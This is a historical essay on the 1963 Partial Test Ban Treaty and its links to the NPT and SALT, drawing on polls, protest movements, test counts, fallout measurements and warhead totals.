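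Johnson had by then lost interest in the fleet, and in September the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, stopped pressing for it. On 10 October Gromyko told Rusk that the treaty must bar any country from transferring nuclear warheads to a non-nuclear state, to an alliance that included non-nuclear states, or to an alliance made up only of them. The two governments settled the wording in November 1966, and it became Article I of the NPT almost unchanged. William Foster, who had led the American side in the test ban talks of January 1963, had suggested a formula in May that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a NATO force. The final text also left existing NATO arrangements alone. The NPT was itself a partial agreement, because its drafters left the hardest question about alliances unanswered to agree on the rest.

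McDonnell attributes this success to three conditions: neither superpower expected the other to gain an advantage, both took a long view of the danger, and each could easily have seen the other cheat, because nobody could hide a multinational fleet. All three concern the subject of the agreement rather than the record of the test ban. McDonnell adds that officials in these years learned to cooperate by trying things out. Foster, Rusk, Gromyko and Dobrynin had all dealt with the test ban and probably learned something from it. But most of them would have handled the NPT even without the test ban, because it was their job.

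The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), gave the test ban a larger role in settling the German question. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) summarises and largely accepts his argument. Trachtenberg traced Khrushchev's threats to West Berlin between 1958 and 1961 to Soviet fear of a West Germany with nuclear weapons. Signing the test ban made it much harder for West Germany to develop them. The Soviet Union had reason to leave West Berlin alone, because a threatened West Germany would be more likely to want a bomb. The United States agreed to keep a large army in West Germany more or less permanently, and Bonn would have put that commitment at risk by starting a nuclear programme. Trachtenberg wrote that the test ban "had come to represent a whole web of understandings".

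Soviet leaders clearly did not think in 1963 that they had settled the German question, since they kept arguing about the Multilateral Force for three more years. Scholars still dispute whether West Germany wanted a bomb at all, and it did not ratify the NPT until 1975. Even so, Trachtenberg makes the best argument that the test ban helped bring about the NPT, because he identifies a specific effect: the test ban got West Germany to accept a first restriction on its nuclear options in return for reassurance about Berlin and American troops.

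### What the NPT borrowed and what it promised

The NPT's drafters drew on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. They recalled its pledge to end all tests and reused its withdrawal clause and the main features of its amendment procedure, with a veto for every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

The 1972 treaty on missile defences also contains a version of the withdrawal clause. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that American officials insisted on it although the Soviet delegates thought it unnecessary. Borrowing clauses saves negotiators time, but it does not explain why governments wanted a treaty.

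The NPT divides its parties into two classes. A state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and may keep its weapons, but it must not pass them on or help others to make them. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and in Article VI all parties agree to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

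Article VI sets no steps or deadline. Cameron, drawing on research by Matthew Harries, points out that it commits the parties to pursue disarmament measures, not to conclude them. Enough non-nuclear states accepted this because they thought the treaty would make them safer and did not want to lose it by holding out for more. The article also let them show their publics that they had not simply accepted second-class status. The NPT did improve on the 1963 test ban treaty in one respect, because it provided for a conference after five years to review whether the parties were keeping their promises. But the preamble's reference to the 1963 treaty fits poorly with the stepping-stone reading, because it repeats a promise that the three original parties had not kept.

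### How SALT began

The United States quickly tried to build on the test ban. In January 1964 Johnson proposed a freeze on the missiles and bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. The freeze would have preserved a large American lead, and the Soviet Union did not accept it.

Johnson's next attempt began with missile defence. By the mid-1960s both countries were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which were meant to destroy incoming warheads. According to Maurer, Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive ABM race while paying for the Vietnam War and his domestic programmes, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. An agreement with the Soviet Union would solve both problems. Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, also believed that if each side could always retaliate, neither would gain anything by building more weapons.

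Johnson and Kosygin discussed missile defences at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, two weeks after the hotline exchanges over the Middle East. McNamara argued that defences would only push the other side into building more missiles. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people, and he wanted any talks to cover offensive missiles as well. The leaders parted without setting a date for negotiations. The chapter *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969* attributes Johnson's failure to start the talks to his and McNamara's overconfident expectation that the Soviet Union would accept inferiority because an arms race would strain its economy.

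A year later the Soviet Union was ready to begin talks. Johnson planned to announce on 21 August 1968 that he would travel there to open them, but Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and he cancelled the trip. The test ban, the hotline and the newly signed NPT did not prevent the invasion or keep the talks on schedule. Interest in the talks survived, however, and delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969, after Richard Nixon had become president.

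The main change since 1964 was in the number of Soviet missiles. Cameron describes a huge build-up in the second half of the decade, which brought the Soviet Union close to parity with the United States. Soviet leaders could now negotiate as equals, and Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that they wanted to turn their new power into prestige. Nixon wanted talks so that he could stop the Soviet build-up before it went further. SALT thus owed a good deal to an arms race that the 1963 treaty had left unrestricted, which makes it harder to credit the treaty with SALT. This doesn't show that the partial ban was the wrong choice, since a comprehensive test ban would not have limited missile numbers either.

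Satellites also let the negotiators do without the on-site inspections that had blocked a comprehensive test ban. By the late 1960s each side could photograph the other's missile silos, submarine yards and large radars from orbit. In the 1972 agreements each party promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant satellites, and not to hide its weapons from them. The 1963 treaty had also relied on each side's own instruments. That was arguably a precedent, but it would have been of little use without satellites. Satellite photographs showed how many launchers each side had, but not how many warheads a missile carried.

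Nixon also faced opposition at home. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 over the first stage of his ABM system, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote. Cameron connects this resistance to the wider revolt against the Vietnam War. Maurer shows how it changed the American position in SALT. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had wanted twelve ABM sites, but he concluded that Congress would not pay for them and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low number as the United States. Public and congressional opposition to weapons spending therefore did help to produce SALT, but it arose from Vietnam and ABM, years after the concern about fallout had faded.

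Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tied arms control to other disputes. *The Decade of Détente*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as writing, "We made progress in settling the Vietnam War something of a condition" for progress on matters the Soviet Union cared about, including arms limitation. This got him little help in Vietnam. Cameron writes that by late 1970 the White House needed a success somewhere and sped up the arms talks to get one.

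There is a stronger case that the NPT influenced SALT than that the test ban did. Johnson announced the coming talks on the day the NPT opened for signature, when the superpowers were asking other countries to give up nuclear weapons for good. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, observed in his paper for the Institute for Strategic Studies' conference *The Super-Powers* (1969) that the non-nuclear states which had signed the NPT now expected some evidence of restraint in return. This expectation gave both governments a reason to be seen negotiating, but it probably had less effect on what they agreed, which followed from their own military and political needs.

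### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The Interim Agreement froze launchers for offensive missiles for five years. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States about 1,050. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 launchers for missiles on submarines and the United States up to 710, but each side could reach its limit only by retiring older launchers.

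The agreements did not limit bombers, missile accuracy or the number of warheads per missile. The United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union partly because it was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and both countries later expanded their arsenals this way. The ABM Treaty also permitted research on new defences but banned testing certain kinds.

Laird supported the agreements but insisted on new weapons that the agreements allowed, including the Trident submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. As with the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1963, the president won the military's support by promising to develop what the agreement still allowed. If any practice carried over from the test ban to SALT, this is the most visible one, and it favours the safety-valve reading.

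Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty also shows that officials can support the same agreement because they expect opposite results from it. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted a permanent limit on a dangerous technology. Laird and his deputy saw a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology had improved and Congress was willing to pay for it, which for Laird made the treaty a step towards more weapons.

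### Common interests as a rival explanation

If the three treaties had a common cause, the most likely candidate is the interests that the United States and the Soviet Union already shared.

Within weeks of the test ban's entry into force, Bull (1963) noted in *Bombs and Balances* that the United States had carried out 259 tests and the Soviet Union 126 before they decided that testing polluted the air. He thought France and China had good reason to see the treaty as an attempt by the established nuclear powers to protect their lead. He also thought the same policies, "if they develop momentum", might produce an agreement against all further acquisition of nuclear weapons. The NPT came close to this five years later.

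Cameron makes the fullest case, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to contain three threats to their position: the unsettled future of Germany, the spread of nuclear technology, and growing discontent at home and among their allies with the cost of the Cold War. He quotes the historian Hal Brands, who held that the spread of nuclear weapons would damage Soviet influence and security no less than American. The timing supports this explanation for the test ban and the NPT. The superpowers were discussing both in 1962, worried mainly about the same two countries throughout, and moved fastest when China tested a nuclear weapon and when India seemed likely to follow.

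It fits SALT less well. Near-parity, reconnaissance satellites that could verify a freeze, and the backlash against the Vietnam War all emerged or became important only after 1963. Bull pointed out in 1969 that a limit on strategic weapons, unlike the test ban, would touch the military balance at its most sensitive point. When he published the paper as *The Scope for Super Power Agreements* (1970), he called the coming talks potentially "the most important formal arms control negotiations of the postwar years". A common interest in avoiding nuclear war lay behind all three treaties, but it is too general to explain why SALT began in 1969 and not in 1964.

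The common-cause explanation still allows the earlier agreements some effect. Bull listed experience of cooperation among the foundations of the improved relationship, along with the fear of war and a shared suspicion of China. He also noted that both governments had offended allies to reach their understandings, which gave them a reason to protect what they had agreed. It is reasonable to think that the NPT would have been harder to negotiate if the superpowers had still been testing in the atmosphere while asking everyone else to renounce nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how much harder.

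In the subtitle of *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (2008), the historian Vojtech Mastny asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, the relaxation of tension between the blocs. Some evidence suggests that it was. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but Burr and Montford record that the Western envoys in Moscow paid this only lip service. Time's *Cold War* reported that summer that West Germany feared such a pact would raise East Germany's standing. Brands, whom McDonnell cites, argued that Khrushchev had softened his opposition to the Multilateral Force in March 1963 but that Gromyko failed to tell the Americans. If so, serious talks on the NPT might have started before China's test. Within fifteen months of the test ban's signing, Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev was out of power, and the improvement in relations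 had produced little more than some minor agreements.

This delay counts against a simple stepping-stone reading, since the goodwill of 1963 was not enough to get the two governments past their first serious disagreement. But it does not support the safety-valve reading, because the Multilateral Force and the change of leaders in Moscow explain the delay without assuming that public pressure had fallen.

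### How strong each link is

In the table, a link is well-documented if agreements or official records show it directly, and plausible if some evidence supports it but other causes could explain the same events.

| Claimed link | Main evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline to its 1971 upgrade | Leaders used the line in 1967, and SALT negotiators improved it | Well documented |
| Hotline to limits on weapons | No sign that it affected what either side would give up | Unsupported |
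| Test ban to the wording of the NPT | Shared withdrawal clause and similar amendment rules | Well documented |
| Test ban to the decision to make the NPT | West Germany's first nuclear restriction, though talks on the subject began in 1962 | Plausible |
| NPT to SALT | Announcement on the day of signature, and pressure from non-nuclear states | Plausible |
| Test ban directly to SALT | A borrowed withdrawal clause, but parity, satellites and ABM costs explain the talks better | Unsupported |
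| Shared interests to the test ban and the NPT | Soundings from 1962, and the same worries about China and West Germany | Well documented |
| Shared interests to all three treaties | Common fear of nuclear war, but several causes of SALT were new | Plausible |

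## What polls and protest movements show about public pressure

Polls and the history of the protest groups are a better guide than diplomats' papers to whether the Limited Test Ban Treaty eased public pressure, because that depends on what people outside government thought and did. Concern about nuclear war fell in the 1960s, but it is hard to say how far, and the treaty was only one of several likely causes.

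### The fall from 64 to 16 per cent

The best-known figures come from Boyer, who wrote that 64 per cent of Americans in 1959 listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem, that only 16 per cent did in 1965, and that the issue soon dropped off the list. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* gives the same percentages but dates the second to 1964 and credits both to the Gallup poll.

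The two percentages may come from different questions. Boyer's footnote cites two sources for them, the 1971 book *Hopes and Fears of the American People* and a collection of Gallup polls. The 1959 figure probably comes from the work of the social psychologist Hadley Cantril, who asked people in many countries an open question about their fears for their country's future, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965)*. Gallup's regular question was "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Someone who fears a future nuclear war may still think unemployment is the biggest problem today, so the change of question could explain much of the drop.

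A fairer starting point is Gallup's regular question in November 1962, just after the Cuban crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports that 21 per cent of the answers that month concerned the Cold War or the general threat of war, and another 3 per cent concerned war with Russia. If Boyer's 16 per cent comes from the same question, concern about war fell by about a third rather than three-quarters. This estimate is uncertain because another 31 per cent of the answers named Cuba, and many of the people who gave them were presumably worried about war too.

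Public concern about nuclear war had clearly declined by the end of the 1960s. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

Gallup also asked whether another world war was likely within five years. In August 1959, 19 per cent of Americans said yes. The figure rose to 53 per cent in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, but had fallen to 24 per cent by April 1963, four months before the treaty. By June 1965 it had risen to 34 per cent. On this measure, fear of war fell before the treaty and grew somewhat after it.

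In one poll, the share of Americans who said a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible fell from 48 per cent in June 1963 to 44 per cent in the middle of August, ten days after the foreign ministers signed the treaty. That result does not fit commentators' description of the public mood that summer as euphoric.

### Protest before and after the treaty

The protest movement was still growing in the early 1960s. In May 1960 thousands filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a SANE rally, and 5,000 of them marched to the United Nations afterwards. Women Strike for Peace, which began in Washington in 1961, soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in sixty cities. In February 1962, 5,000 students went to Washington to lobby and march for disarmament.

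Boyer found that some of this activity stopped abruptly. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons also fell steeply in number after 1963. SANE survived but turned to other work. At its July 1966 board meeting, disarmament, nuclear tests and non-proliferation shared ninth place on an agenda that otherwise dealt with Vietnam and related matters. SANE split the next year over how closely to work with the radical wing of the anti-war movement, and in 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

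In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held marches between London and Aldermaston, where the government designed its nuclear weapons. They drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. CND, too, faded in the mid-1960s. But Easter marches elsewhere initially kept growing, from about 200,000 people in thirteen countries in the spring of 1962 to half a million in twenty countries by 1964.

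Crowd size is a rough measure of a movement's strength, since the weather or a famous speaker can change it. Annual membership and income figures would be better, but Boyer's evidence is mostly conventions, minutes, magazine articles and complaints from frustrated activists. It shows that the American groups declined, but not exactly when or by how much.

In his article for Peace Magazine, Lawrence Wittner gave three reasons for the decline. Some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Many, like the general public, believed that the treaty and the improvement in Soviet-American relations had ended the nuclear crisis. Others left to oppose the Vietnam War or work for other causes. Only the second reason supports the safety-valve reading.

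### Fallout as a harm that people could see

The usual explanation of how the treaty reduced pressure starts with strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body treats like calcium. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. In 1959 it began to appear in American wheat and milk. SANE campaigned effectively on children's exposure. One advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, frowning as he looked at a young girl.

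The treaty greatly reduced this harm. Boyer called the result a "loss of immediacy" and quoted the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled" and that people therefore hardly think about them. Boyer thought this loss reinforced itself. With no explosions to report, newspapers and film-makers paid less attention to nuclear weapons, and television, which needs pictures, had little to show, so the public had fewer reminders of them.

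A small study from 1970 gives this idea some support. Two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The students were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards, but Boyer doubted that the effect would last.

The polls suggest fallout influenced most Americans less than this explanation requires. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of elites on nuclear testing. The share of people who could explain fallout rose from 17 per cent in 1955 to 56 per cent in 1961, but in late 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was enough radiation in the air to be dangerous at the time. Only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or supporting a ban. When pollsters asked an open question about the most important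 problem or election issue, between 1 and 5 per cent mentioned nuclear testing.

Graham also found that, on average, 60 per cent of Americans wanted their country to continue testing, while 67 per cent supported an agreement under which the Soviet Union would stop as well. Campaigners tended to confuse these two opinions. In surveys from 1955 and 1956, 80 per cent opposed an American halt to hydrogen bomb tests, but most of these people favoured a halt by all countries. By March 1962, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, at least 60 per cent favoured American tests above ground, despite the fallout.

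These findings are consistent with a narrower version of the visible-harm explanation. A protest movement needs only a small share of the population, and the 10 to 20 per cent who worried most about fallout could have supplied nearly all the marchers and donors. If the treaty satisfied many of them, it could have badly weakened the movement without changing other people's opinions much.

### Cuba, civil rights and Vietnam

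Gallup's regular question gives some idea of what else people were thinking about. The table shows how many answers in Smith's data were about foreign affairs of any kind, and how many were about Cuba.

| Date | Foreign affairs, including Cuba (%) | Cuba (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | 35 | Under 1 |
| November 1962 | 72 | 31 |
| December 1962 | 61 | 21 |
| March 1964 | 28 | 4 |
| June 1964 | 20 | 2 |
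| February 1965 | 53 | Under 1 |

Between November 1962 and March 1964, the share for foreign affairs fell by 44 percentage points, with Cuba accounting for 27 of them. Concern about Cuba was still above 20 per cent in March 1963 but had dropped to 3 per cent by September, so much of the fall may have come before the treaty. Foreign affairs also attracted little more attention in June 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, than in March 1964. Part of the apparent drop in concern after the treaty was therefore a return to pre-crisis levels.

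However, relief about Cuba would not necessarily weaken the demand for a test ban. Boyer noted that opposition to testing tended to grow when relations with the Soviet Union improved and to shrink when they worsened. This makes sense if people wanted to stop testing only when they thought the Soviet Union might stop too. If that pattern held, the calmer months of 1963 should have helped the campaigners.

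Civil rights drew much of the public's attention in 1964. At the end of July, after riots in Harlem, 60 per cent of Americans named racial issues as the country's most important problem, while 8 per cent named international problems, the next most common answer (Lyons, in *The Darkest Hours of Racial Unrest*). The civil rights movement also changed how young activists wanted to work, because its sit-ins and marches seemed more promising than SANE's newspaper advertisements and famous sponsors. Some of the disarmament movement's troubles were older than the treaty. Many students had fallen out with SANE in 1960, when it barred communists from membership after a senator accused it of harbouring them.

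The Vietnam War explains the later years best. The United States escalated the war in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union had collapsed. A few groups switched earlier, including Students for Peace and Disarmament at the University of Wisconsin, which dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. The timing suggests that the treaty and the war may together have drawn activists away, since those who thought the nuclear danger was under control would have found it easier to leave.

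Some activists said so at the time. Soon after the governments announced the treaty, Students for a Democratic Society, which became the main radical student organisation of the 1960s, issued a manifesto. It cited the test ban as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and could be trusted to do so, and concluded that radicals should concentrate on American interventions abroad. The group's organisers in poor neighbourhoods then found that residents cared far more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, a leader of the scientists who had campaigned for international control of atomic energy, said that the easing of the Cuban conflict, the test ban and better relations with the Soviet Union had let the public turn to other matters.

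The manifesto and Rabinowitch's article are the most direct evidence for the safety-valve reading, because people who cared about the issue were explaining the change as it happened. They show that the treaty reassured some activists, but not how many would have stayed involved without it.

### What would separate the causes

Each explanation implies a different timing for the decline. If relief after the Cuban missile crisis was the main cause, concern and activity should have fallen steadily from November 1962. A sudden drop in the autumn of 1963 would suggest that the treaty was the main cause, while a sudden drop after February 1965 would suggest Vietnam.

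Smith's table gives no totals for foreign affairs between December 1962 and March 1964, which leaves a gap in the published polls for the most important period. But he reports how many people named Cuba in March and September 1963, so Gallup evidently asked the question in both months. Researchers could use those surveys to count the answers about nuclear war before and after the treaty.

Poll questions about the likelihood of war are less helpful. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that American pollsters had asked them about 200 times since 1944, but almost never after 1963. He also found that conciliatory acts by the superpowers tended to reduce the fear of war, so the treaty plausibly did too. The lack of later polls makes it hard to tell whether any such effect lasted.

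Monthly records of SANE's members and donations would be more useful still, because they would show what committed supporters did. SANE's papers, including the minutes Boyer consulted, are at Swarthmore College. A comparison with Britain would also help, because Britons shared the relief over Cuba and the treaty but their country sent no troops to Vietnam. CND's decline suggests that American events were not the whole explanation, although the war drew in British protesters too.

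On present evidence, the treaty probably weakened the organised movement, especially in the United States and among students. There is much less reason to think it caused most of the fall in general concern about nuclear war.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

Public pressure returned about fifteen years later. Peace Magazine lists three causes: accidents at nuclear power plants had revived the fear of radiation, the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to work on nuclear weapons again, and relations between the superpowers had worsened. By 1980 American groups were uniting behind the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union should together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze went much further than the 1963 treaty. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York, and polls found that up to 80 per cent of Americans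 supported a freeze, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

The campaign shows that the public could still become alarmed after the treaty. It also shows that a mass movement could grow without fallout from weapons tests, although the power plant accidents gave people another visible reminder of radiation. Talk in both Washington and Moscow of fighting a nuclear war also seems to have contributed much to its growth. This fits Wittner's general view, summarised in a Wilson Center introduction to documents on the European peace movement, that protest rose and fell with the sense of nuclear crisis. If he is right, a partial agreement reduces pressure for as long as it makes the danger seem smaller, and the next crisis can bring the pressure back.

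By then, however, multiple warheads had made both arsenals much larger than in 1963. It is unclear how much the freeze campaign achieved. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Wittner and other historians of the peace movement partly credit protesters for the change in Reagan's policy. Others, such as Paul Lettow, emphasise Reagan's own wish to get rid of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 also mattered, and his influence is hard to separate from that of the campaign, which had already passed its peak.

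### Could pressure have won more in the 1960s?

Public opinion influenced American policy on testing. Eisenhower said that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and Dulles warned him that the political losses from more tests would outweigh their slight military gains (OpEdNews' *From the Partial Test Ban* (2023)). A testing halt followed in 1958.

But public pressure worked slowly, and its effects were mostly marginal. Graham found that the Eisenhower administration responded to pressure after the 1954 Bikini test with press conferences, scientific studies and a new disarmament adviser, while the president continued to oppose a test ban. He took about three years to change his mind, and technical advice and his own growing interest in an agreement also influenced him.

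Graham thought the campaigners were indirectly responsible for the test ban treaty being limited instead of comprehensive. They concentrated on fallout and on stopping American tests, but most people did not want the United States to stop unless the Soviet Union did too. This focus hid the much greater support for a mutual ban. Kennedy, he argued, learned how strong that support was only after he had decided to negotiate a limited treaty.

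This probably goes too far. Better polling might have made Kennedy bolder with the Senate, but it would not have persuaded Khrushchev to accept more inspections or the Joint Chiefs of Staff to give up underground tests. Most voters supported a comprehensive ban, but few cared enough about testing to change their vote if a senator opposed it.

The freeze campaign is a useful check on Graham's more general claim that opinion above 80 per cent "sweeps all political opposition away". His cases ended in 1980, and a few years later the freeze came close to that level of support without becoming policy. A government can apparently go against a large majority in the polls, particularly when the agreement also needs a rival power's consent.

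Public pressure might have had a better chance of winning a ban on underground tests in the late 1960s, after seismologists had removed much of the technical objection to one. A movement as large as the one in 1962 could have asked the president why the tests were continuing, and his officials would have found it harder to blame verification. It would still have had to overcome opposition from the weapons laboratories and Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs. Without such a movement, neither the laboratories nor the president had much need to defend underground testing in public.

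## What counts of tests and warheads show

Fallout dropped sharply within a few years of the 1963 treaty, but the counts of tests and warheads give much less support to Kennedy's claim that the treaty would inhibit the arms race.

### Tests per year

The official American list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015), contains 1,026 tests, not counting 28 conducted jointly with Britain. The standard source for the Soviet Union is a list of 715 tests that two Russian ministries published in 1996. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016* gives yearly figures for both countries.

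The two countries carried out 521 tests up to the end of 1962 and 1,177 from 1964 onwards, so about two-thirds of their tests came after the treaty. Annual averages are a fairer measure because the second period is much longer, but they depend heavily on the choice of years.

| Period | United States, tests per year | Soviet Union, tests per year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 33.8 |
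| 1961–62 | 53.0 | 69.0 | 122.0 |
| 1951–62 | 24.5 | 18.3 | 42.8 |
| 1964–72 | 40.6 | 17.4 | 58.0 |
| 1964–90 | 24.8 | 18.3 | 43.1 |

From 1951 to 1958 the United States carried out 188 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 82, a total of 270 in eight years. From 1964 to 1972, between the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the first SALT agreements, they carried out 365 and 157, a total of 522 in nine years. The average number of tests per year was about 70 per cent higher in the second period than in the first, but about half that of 1961–62, when the two countries carried out 244 tests in two years.

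Both baselines are misleading, because the first leaves out the surge in testing after the moratorium and the second covers only that surge. The average for 1951 to 1962, which includes the surge and the two years without tests before it, is almost the same as the average for 1964 to 1990. This is probably the fairest long-run comparison, and it shows no slowdown. But it hides a decline within the later period, when American tests fell from 56 in 1968 to 14 in 1980.

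The counts also depend on what qualifies as a test. Both countries sometimes set off several devices at once and recorded them as one test. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, count 969 Soviet explosions in the 715 tests. The Soviet Union began this practice only in 1965, so all the extra explosions came after the treaty. Counting them brings its average after the treaty to about 28 explosions a year, 50 percent more than in 1951–62. But 124 of the later Soviet tests were for civilian purposes, such as making underground storage cavities or putting out gas-well fires.

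### The move underground

The next table shows where the tests took place.

| Country and period | In the air, in space or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| United States, to 1962 | 211 | 89 |
| United States, from 1963 | 0 | 726 |
| Soviet Union, to 1962 | 219 | 2 |
| Soviet Union, from 1963 | 0 | 494 |

The treaty changed Soviet practice more than American practice. The United States had already conducted 57 underground tests in 1962 and never exceeded that number afterwards. It had been testing year-round since September 1961, rather than in separate series as in the 1950s. Burr and Montford's complaint that the treaty made underground testing routine is therefore only partly right for the United States, where the routine was two years old by then. The treaty, together with Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs, helped to keep it going.

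The explosions did become much smaller. Norris and Cochran put the total yield of Soviet tests at 220 megatons for 1961 and 1962 together, including one bomb of about 50 megatons, and at 38 megatons for all the years after 1963. The American total after 1963 was about the same.

The Soviet Union again gave up its largest explosions but kept testing at a high rate when the superpowers capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, a limit they began to observe in 1976. According to yearly figures in Norris and Cochran, Soviet yield fell from an average of about 3.9 megatons a year in 1970–75 to 0.9 in 1977–84, while the number of tests rose from 20 a year to 25.

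Much of this activity was secret. An earlier official list, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, includes only 24 American tests for 1972 to 1974, but the current list includes 73. Anyone following the announcements at the time would have thought testing had fallen much further than it had.

### Fallout after the treaty

UNSCEAR's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a report by the United Nations committee on radiation, gives the measured annual fallout of strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere. It dropped from 97 petabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) in 1963 to 29 in 1965 and 6 in 1967, a fall of 94 per cent in four years. By 1976 it was 1 petabecquerel.

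The treaty was responsible for only part of this drop. The superpowers had finished their atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, and debris high in the atmosphere takes about a year to come down, so fallout would have started to decline anyway. It had also dropped during the moratorium, from 39 petabecquerels in 1959 to 10 in 1960, before new tests drove it up tenfold. The treaty prevented another rebound of this kind.

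Radioactive carbon-14 in the air also peaked around 1963. But *The Technical Details*, from the American atmospheric research agency NOAA, attributes most of the later decline to absorption by oceans and plants, so carbon-14 is a less direct measure of what the treaty achieved.

The average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. People who lived near the test sites had received far more. By the 1990s the average had fallen below 0.006 millisieverts a year.

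France and China did not join the treaty. After 1963 France carried out another 46 atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China carried out 23, the last in 1980. From 1968 Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere, but the yearly amounts were less than a tenth of the 1963 level.

### Leaks from underground tests

Some underground tests leaked, or vented, gas and dust through cracks in the ground or up the shaft. UNSCEAR reports that 32 underground tests in Nevada contaminated land outside the test site. That is about 4 per cent of the underground tests there, though the figure doesn't separate leaks before and after the treaty. The best-known case is the Baneberry test of December 1970, when a cloud of radioactive dust burst out of the ground. The Atomic Energy Commission then stopped testing for about six months to improve containment.

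Some radioactive releases were deliberate. American crews drilled into the cavity to take samples or flushed gas out of tunnels, and the U.S. Department of Energy records these releases as well as accidental ones. Excavation tests also threw debris into the air by design. The first Soviet civilian nuclear explosion, in January 1965, used a 140-kiloton device to dig a reservoir.

The record of leaks from underground tests is incomplete, and UNSCEAR asked for a fuller list of which tests leaked and how much radioactive material escaped. But IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, concludes that the more than 1,850 underground tests exposed people to less radiation than the smaller number of atmospheric tests. The treaty therefore worked as a public health measure, despite the leaks.

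### Warheads and launchers

The table gives approximate warhead totals, including short-range weapons. The American figures are based on data the Pentagon declassified in 2010, and the Soviet figures are estimates by outside analysts.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 | 41,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 |

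Some estimates put the Soviet stockpile in 1986 as high as 45,000 warheads. The combined American and Soviet total roughly doubled between the test ban and the mid-1980s, and all of the net growth was Soviet. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and then shrank as the armed forces retired many short-range and air-defence weapons.

The American total does not show the rise in long-range warheads. Between 1972 and 1990 the United States nearly doubled its long-range warheads, and the Soviet Union roughly quadrupled its own. By 1990 each had more than 10,000 on its missiles and bombers.

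Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) made this possible despite the freeze on missile launchers in SALT. A MIRVed missile carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring stage. After the main rocket burns out, this stage adjusts its course before releasing each warhead, so that each can hit a different target.

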